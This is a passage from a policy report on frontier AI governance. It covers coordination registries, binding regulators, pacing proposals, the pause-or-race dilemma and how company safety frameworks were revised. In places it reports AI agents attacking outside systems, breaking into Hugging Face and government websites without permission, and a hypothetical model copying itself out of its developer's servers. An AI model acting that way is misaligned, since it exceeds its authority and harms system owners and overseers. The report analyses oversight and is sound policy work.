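The last dependency worries her most. Congress can cancel state laws in a single vote, but reliable tests take years to develop, so there might be a period when neither level of government has working rules. OpenAI does say the override should come once the federal framework is "in place", but that only helps if "in place" means that CAISI can do the work, not just that Congress has passed the law. Definitions can take a long time too. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

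Khan also objects to the deadline rule, because it makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She doubts that the country needs a new industry of certified assessors for roughly five frontier developers, when government staff could do the work and might be more independent. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its measures with developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks the industry wrote is in effect an industry regime.

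As designed, the evaluation would change what companies disclose, but it would change a release decision only if a company feared bad publicity, a lawsuit or the loss of customers. OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and losing the government as a customer could matter a good deal to a company. The government could refuse to buy a model even if it had no power to stop its release.

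### Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry

OpenAI's evaluation takes place before a model is released. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers what happens if prevention fails. Companies have written down when they will tighten their own safeguards, but there is no shared plan for a model that copies itself out of a developer's systems, or a cyberattack that disables the safety controls in a biology laboratory. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority.

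1. An independent panel of technical experts, with rotating membership, writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file "if-then" plans. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do, and what resources it has set aside.
3. The registry's staff compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.
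4. The organisations practise their responses. The panel uses the results, along with any real incidents, to update the scenarios.

Suppose a developer plans to respond to an escaped model by shutting down its own servers and investigating. A cloud provider plans to search its network for copies as soon as the developer raises the alarm. Each plan is sensible, but the developer never promised to alert the provider, so the search might never start. Someone who read both plans beforehand would see the problem.

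Many people could see the scenarios, but the plans might be shared only with the public authority and the organisations involved. Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act. The quality of its plans could determine how often auditors visit and how much capital it must hold.

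He thinks organisations will prepare too little without such rewards, because everyone benefits from preparation but only some pay for it. If a measure costs a company *C* and is worth *B* to society, society gains when *B* is greater than *C*, but a company that receives only a share *s* of the benefit gains only when *s* × *B* is greater than *C*. For example, a $20 million measure worth $100 million to society would lose money for a company that received a tenth of the benefit. Companies also have reasons to stay vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms, and one that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed.

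Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point lay, they stopped contributing enough, even if they wanted to cooperate. This supports his proposal only in part, because a registry would show each organisation what the others planned to do but not where the danger begins.

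He acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out, which could create false confidence. The bonds and capital rules are meant to prevent empty promises, but they would probably need legislation. His minimum version has only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. That version is easier to start but gives companies much less reason to keep their word. It could begin in one country, one industry or a group of companies, so it doesn't need a single centre for the whole network.

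### Ostrom and the case for several centres

The best-known argument that people can govern a shared problem without a central authority comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), described arrangements that fit neither category. Much of her work concerned resources such as forests and irrigation systems, where each person's use can leave less for the others. Standard game theory predicts that people who share such a resource will overuse it. Ostrom reports that letting participants in experiments talk to one another reduced overuse and raised their joint earnings, even though nobody could enforce what they said. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

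The findings on communication are encouraging for Mengesha's minimum registry, which consists mostly of communication. But farmers who share a canal suffer directly when it runs dry, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have no say in its release. The companies that do have a say earn money from releasing models quickly.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to international policy in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that no single government or body can keep up with AI, and that a "network of networks" can adapt faster and survive the failure of any one part. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but think this creates natural experiments in which some approaches succeed and others fail.

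### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) offer a plan that could start without a centre. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, they argue that the abilities to build a system, check it and stop it are in different hands, with nothing to connect them. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
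- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer must include a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. It must also describe a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. These conditions make it harder to reply with a general statement about taking safety seriously.

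They propose three measures to go with the questions. For every consequential decision, the organisation would record who was responsible, who objected and what happened to the objection. These decisions include the release itself and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

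Another measure is an independent supervisor inside each company, with the same access as an employee and the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor. The proposal is modelled on banking, where supervisors can start by asking questions and escalate to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that formal powers are not enough. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

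The remaining measure compares how long a company takes to build a new system with how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every three months, and one team needs five months to review each finished model. After a year, the company has built four models and the team has finished reviewing one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved work "review debt". They treat this comparison as a warning, not a measure of safety, because a long review can still be poor. Each company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step. They cite the breach at Hugging Face as an example of slow checking, since OpenAI's engineers saw early signs about two months before the company understood their significance.

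The plan would proceed in three stages:

1. **Publication.** A company names who holds each power, keeps the decision record, and publishes its two times and its rule for moving on. It can do all this alone without revealing much about its technology.
2. **Contract.** Companies agree to give an outside supervisor the power to stop them. The limits on training and release would take effect only after a set number had signed, so that the first would not fall behind its competitors.
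3. **Law.** Legislation binds companies that refuse to sign or try to withdraw.

The pressure to publish would come from several groups. Investors could demand answers before buying shares, hospitals and banks could demand them before buying a model, and legislatures could make them a condition of public funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that companies with good answers will win more customers, but they accept that if buyers don't ask, the first company to publish will pay for better governance and get nothing in return.

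To support starting small, they collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule. This is weak evidence because they chose the examples themselves, and a list of surviving rules leaves out the small beginnings that led nowhere. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose as an interest.

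The plan becomes less decentralised as it goes on. At the contract stage, an independent body would manage the common fund, decide what counts as a completed review and hear disputes that a company's board had not resolved. It would be a central authority, but only for companies that signed the contract.

### Different audiences want different things

Having several checks creates what Julia Black calls a legitimacy dilemma in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*. A regulator without legal powers works only if others accept its right to judge them, but the groups whose acceptance it needs may want opposite things. Companies may trust a body run by industry technical experts, while campaign groups trust one with broad public representation, so winning over one group can mean losing the other.

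AI evaluators face the same problem. A company will show more to an evaluator that keeps secrets, but the public will trust one that publishes its findings. A security agency may share classified information with an evaluator only if it stays quiet about some of the most important results. One organisation would struggle to satisfy all three. Several organisations could each satisfy one, but then no audience would see all the findings.

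Cooperation also requires compromise. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither would accept its blacklists of countries that broke the rules, so it had to stop blacklisting. Black also describes how ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, kept changing its structure to please different critics and, in the account she cites, ended up with little legitimacy from anyone. Kerry and colleagues, however, use ICANN as evidence that self-organised governance can last. Both can be right, because Black was writing in 2008 and ICANN later adopted a new system of accountability.

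Shared work also blurs responsibility, as Jessop warned. It is hard to hold the body that wrote a standard responsible for how another enforced it, or the enforcer responsible for rules it did not write. Black sets out three possibilities: one regulator answers for everyone, each answers for the whole system, or each answers only for its own part. Without a central authority, the last is the easiest to arrange, but it can leave nobody to answer for a failure that falls between two organisations' parts.

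### Do governments still have enough power?

A government can convene the others only if they have a reason to come. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman doubts that public authorities still hold the power that matters in AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance by Matthijs Maas, he observes that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. When the members of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

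Chesterman thinks states still have some power. US export controls, for example, have limited other countries' access to advanced chips. But that power depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the files that contain certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule, although it kept controls on chips.

His doubts apply to decentralised steering too. If a few companies control the models and much of the computing power, even many outside checks may have little effect. He also thinks major international institutions usually form only after a crisis, as the United Nations did. The treaty to protect the ozone layer shows that governments can sometimes act sooner. Mengesha wants organisations to coordinate before a crisis, because AI may leave them too little time to learn from one.

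### What would show that a centre is needed

Duplicated tests are the easiest sign to look for that a coordinator is needed, but they are ambiguous. Suppose two testers each miss 30% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%, so the second test is well worth having. But the second test adds nothing if they use the same method and make the same mistakes, because together they will still miss 30%. Duplication points to the need for a coordinator when the second test adds nothing and uses up experts who could have tested something else. Rivalry between US and UK testers could make such waste more likely if it stopped them from sharing methods.

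Conflicting demands would be stronger evidence. One authority might require a company to publish how testers broke its safeguards, while another forbids publication for security reasons. The two authorities might resolve this themselves. If they can't, and companies follow whichever demand costs less to meet, somebody needs the standing to decide. Black notes that systems with no single authority may have no lead interpreter of their rules.

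The clearest evidence on whether shared steering needs a centre would come from a failed joint response. Investigators would need to establish what each organisation knew, when it knew it and what it expected the others to do. If several had parts of the warning but nobody put them together, a convener or a registry might have helped. If organisations that had only exchanged plans responded successfully, that would count against the need for a centre. If everyone had the warning in time and the company carried on anyway, better coordination would not have helped, because nobody had the power to stop the company.

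## The case for a binding authority that can stop a company

If a company can ignore every warning, somebody may need the power to stop it. People who take this view think competition and investors' money set the pace of frontier AI, so one company's good intentions change little. They argue that only an authority that can compel every company at once could slow the industry down.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company can slow only its own work. If it pauses while the others continue, it may lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. They also cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years, and a company has to meet them whether or not it has a new model to sell.

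In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames a system in which a handful of companies race for market share and investors' cash with little to restrain them. In a newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic's chief executive was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public.

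### What the heads of the companies said

In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies said publicly that frontier AI was advancing too fast, though some reporting exaggerated their statements.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went first, on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of further AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

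1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

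Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Amodei had called for a "global slowdown". He wanted one eventually, but as the last step, and he doubted how far it could go. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". He also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added, "we will do the same". That was a promise to admit evaluators, as the article *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reports, although its headline applies the promise to the slowdown.

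OpenAI did slow down later in the month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile.

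According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the direction was right but the details still needed work. That is not an endorsement of a regulator, and in October he argued that it was too early to regulate AI.

The heads of three rival companies agreed that the pace was a problem, but they were not asking for an authority that could stop them. Amodei's September plan mainly proposed requiring companies to admit evaluators and allowing them to coordinate. OpenAI's pause also counts against the strongest version of the argument from competition, because it shows that a leading company can stop work for a while without being forced to, although OpenAI could not make its rivals stop too.

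### Why each company races

An example shows how companies can all prefer a slower pace and still not slow down. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for a company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

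If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pause doesn't change this incentive, since a company that expects its rival to keep the promise still gains by breaking its own.

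An authority can change the choice by punishing companies that race. Suppose it detects racing with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. On average, racing now brings 4 − *pF* if the rival pauses and 2 − *pF* if the rival races. Pausing still brings 3 or 1. Pausing becomes the better choice when

*p* × *F* > 1

With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 4, which is more than a company gets in its best possible outcome. With a 10% chance, it has to be above 10, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it. If the authority catches 90% of racers, a penalty of a little over 1.1 is enough. A regulator that can inspect companies therefore needs much smaller fines than one that relies on published reports.

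Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf argues that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. In the example, *p* × *F* is zero if there is no penalty, however good the detection.

The power to stop a company is a weak deterrent on its own. If an authority catches a company racing and only makes it pause, the company ends up where it would have been had it paused from the start, so it loses nothing by racing. But stopping a company can prevent a disaster, whereas a fine comes afterwards, and this is the main reason to want both powers.

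### What the example leaves out

Reputation can make pausing worthwhile for a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If the combined reward for pausing from recruits, customers and investors is greater than 1, a company will pause without any regulator.

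A little evidence suggests that investors do not always punish delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement.

Companies also deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose each pauses until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the future loss is worth *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 1 when *d* is above one half. A patient company would therefore keep pausing, provided its rival could detect cheating and it expected later rounds to matter. But a company that expects self-improving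 AI to give the winner a permanent lead may treat the current round as the last, and race.

A company's own fear of disaster can also deter it from racing, much as a fine would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If racing adds a chance *q* of a disaster that would cause the company a loss of *D*, the company has reason to pause when *q* × *D* is above 1. But it may count only its own losses, which are small compared with everyone else's. And if it thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway, it will expect its own restraint to prevent nothing, so it will race. Convincing evidence that the rival has paused may be enough to make such a company pause too, without any threat of punishment.

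It is hard to measure how much difference compulsion makes, but Anthropic offers a rough indication. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Anthropic may be willing to wait longer if its rivals have to do the same, or it may have named a high figure because it expected legislators to cut it.

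### Who wants binding rules, and what kind

Anthropic had asked for some compulsory oversight before September; The Decoder reported in June that the company wanted binding audits of frontier models. Amodei's November essay went further and proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

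In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The assumption matters because a speed limit makes sense only if companies can solve the safety problems in the time it gives them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

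Other senators proposed narrower laws:

- Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to make safety reviews mandatory. Republicans blocked it on 29 September, the day the companies signed the September accord. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that he will try again.
- John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, known as the "kill switch" bill, about two weeks earlier. The Senate blocked that as well, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
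- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes.
- A separate group of negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that it would override state AI laws.

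An authority that can block a model is the clearest example of one that can stop a company. A mandatory review is weaker unless a bad result has consequences. OpenAI's blueprint has the same limit because it leaves the release decision to the developer.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The block does not show that most senators opposed Kennedy's bill, because he had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. But the slower route looked no easier. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that negotiators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

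Two international proposals followed in November. In one, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He has no power to impose a framework, and governments would have to decide whether the overseers could do more than inspect and report.

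A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. As proposed, the compact would state what governments expect of companies, but each government would still need its own law to enforce it.

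### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a binding authority is that one country cannot bind another. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the United States held back its own companies and China did not, companies beyond the reach of American regulators might build the dangerous models anyway. The pause-or-race example applies to countries too, but no world government exists to impose the penalty.

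One reply is that a country with a lead can give up some of it. If its companies were eight months ahead, a law that delayed them by five months would still leave them in front, but a one-year delay would put them behind. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so any such law is a gamble. Amodei would protect the lead by keeping US export controls on AI chips while American companies slow down. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed on with China.

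Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have inspected each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI is probably harder to inspect, because the same chips can train a dangerous model and do ordinary commercial work. But a national law could do a lot without a treaty, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies.

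Friendly governments do not always have the same powers either. Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing companies can discuss safety limits. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. An agreement that was legal in the United States might still expose the companies to an EU antitrust case.

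### Who would control the regulator

Companies would have a reason to try to capture a regulator that could stop them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Their suspicion has some basis, because a limit on the speed of progress tends to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may still be sincere, since a rule can be good for both the public and the company that proposes it. But legislators have a reason to take advice from people with no financial stake, and to check whether a rule would burden small developers more than large ones.

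A binding regulator could also come under political control. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, then presided over the signing of a safety accord later that month. A regulator that answered to a president could change course just as quickly. It could also delay a company that had annoyed the government or approve a favoured one too easily. The White House already influences CAISI.

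Legislators can limit this discretion by writing the trigger into law. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a trigger to the rule that makes a stock exchange suspend trading when prices move past a set level. The exchange chooses the level while markets are calm, so nobody has to decide during a panic. For AI, the law might forbid release after a specified test failure and let the company appeal to a court. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for, so an official would still need some freedom to act on new ones.

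Courts can also act without a new regulator. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge who granted such a request would be independent of the White House but would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, probably with help from experts hired by each side.

### Freezing early mistakes

Hassabis objects to regulating AI before people fully understand it. In an October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he called this completely wrong because it would almost certainly produce the wrong regulation, which he thinks does more harm than none.

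The harm could include delays to useful work. Amodei, who supports regulation, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A regulator that wrongly held back a model for medical research might cause deaths, and nobody could identify which people died because of the delay.

Waiting is also risky because legislatures move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislators who waited until everybody understood the technology might end up regulating models that were no longer in use. But Amodei does not think acting early is always right. He believes a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from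 them about controlling powerful ones, but that researchers could now make good use of the time.

A law is less likely to lock in mistakes if it specifies who can stop a model and leaves the technical tests to a document that officials revise more often. Congress could also make the power expire unless legislators renewed it. Another advantage of Amodei's waiting period is that it can begin without anyone first measuring how dangerous a model is. Somebody would still have to define what counts as using one model to improve the next. If AI already writes most of a company's code, a broad definition could stop much of its ordinary engineering for two or three months, while a narrow one might miss the work the rule is meant to slow.

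## Do companies keep their own safety frameworks when it costs them?

Companies themselves wrote most of the detailed rules on when they should hold back a frontier model. A company can easily keep its frontier safety framework while its models are weak. But if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company must delay, spend money or rewrite the framework. Since 2025, companies have done all three.

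### From a test result to a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds concerns biological and chemical weapons, and works like this:

1. The policy describes the dangerous ability. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
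2. Anthropic tests the model. One method is an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model's help than without it.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. Classifiers screen conversations for dangerous content, outsiders earn rewards for finding ways around them, and security controls make the model harder to steal.
4. Staff write a Risk Report on the danger that remains and whether the benefits justify it.
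5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model can go on sale between them. The company promises a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

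OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

### Who decides, and what a rival can change

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which dates from 2025.

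| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who may override | Board and Trust, whose approval is compulsory only if the case for going ahead leans on rivals' risks | The board | Not clearly stated |
| Do outsiders check compliance? | Yes, a review of procedure about once a year | Outside testing and advice at OpenAI's discretion | Outside input at Google's discretion |
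| If a rival releases without equivalent safeguards | No duty to delay | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions | Some safeguards are only recommendations to the whole industry |

Anthropic has the most developed outside check, but the yearly reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must also get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important evidence. The Trust can request a review at other times.

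The last row matters most when compliance is expensive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, to determine that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

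Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it will delay. One is that it has a model above the AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic would then match or exceed. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival. The first is also unlikely to arise soon. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

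### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

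Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

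Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He thinks blaming competitive pressure alone is oversimplified but not wrong.

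Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons with the new version. But a promise to stop is valuable because it still holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. About five weeks later, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is true of any company, with or without a policy.

Smaller revisions are harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that hurried testing had been of lower quality. That may well be right, but a company avoiding its own deadlines could have made the same change.

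OpenAI made the main revision to its framework in April 2025. Previously, Fortune (2025) reports, the company had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework it could release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The old limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI said it made the change because safety would increasingly depend on safeguards that work in the real world. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the safety-tracking site AI Lab Watch, called the new text "clearly better but underspecified" and inadequate against models that pursue aims of their own.

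OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a risk category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company published in May 2026 to match new laws in California and the European Union.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs those decisions.

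Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best existing score on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 20% and 60%. Their totals are 45% and 40%, but the ceiling is 70%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. The gap was widest in governance, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. Companies cannot easily blame immature science for low governance scores, because other industries have long known how to appoint risk officers and run audits.

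These percentages measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company might do more or less than that. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. All of them worked at SaferAI, and three had helped design the benchmark. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so its 34% is for the earlier version, which still contained the promise to pause.

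Most companies write in their safety frameworks that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who could veto a decision to continue. A company can keep such a promise without changing anything. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies another reason to word them cautiously.

### When the threshold did change something

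The clearest case of a company following its safety framework despite the drawbacks dates from May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. The safeguards used computing power and inconvenienced some legitimate users. Anthropic had published its plans for them, including classifiers and special access for trusted users, in October 2024, so its intentions were on record well before the model that triggered the safeguards.

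Even so, eight days before meeting the requirement, Anthropic narrowed it by amending the policy so that the stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat would come from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that the few employees able to steal it added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard to one it could meet by the launch.

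In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

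The framework was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. The company also cited its agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. But one measure can be traced to the framework's threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended monitoring beyond training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. The company's account contains no other explanation for that step.

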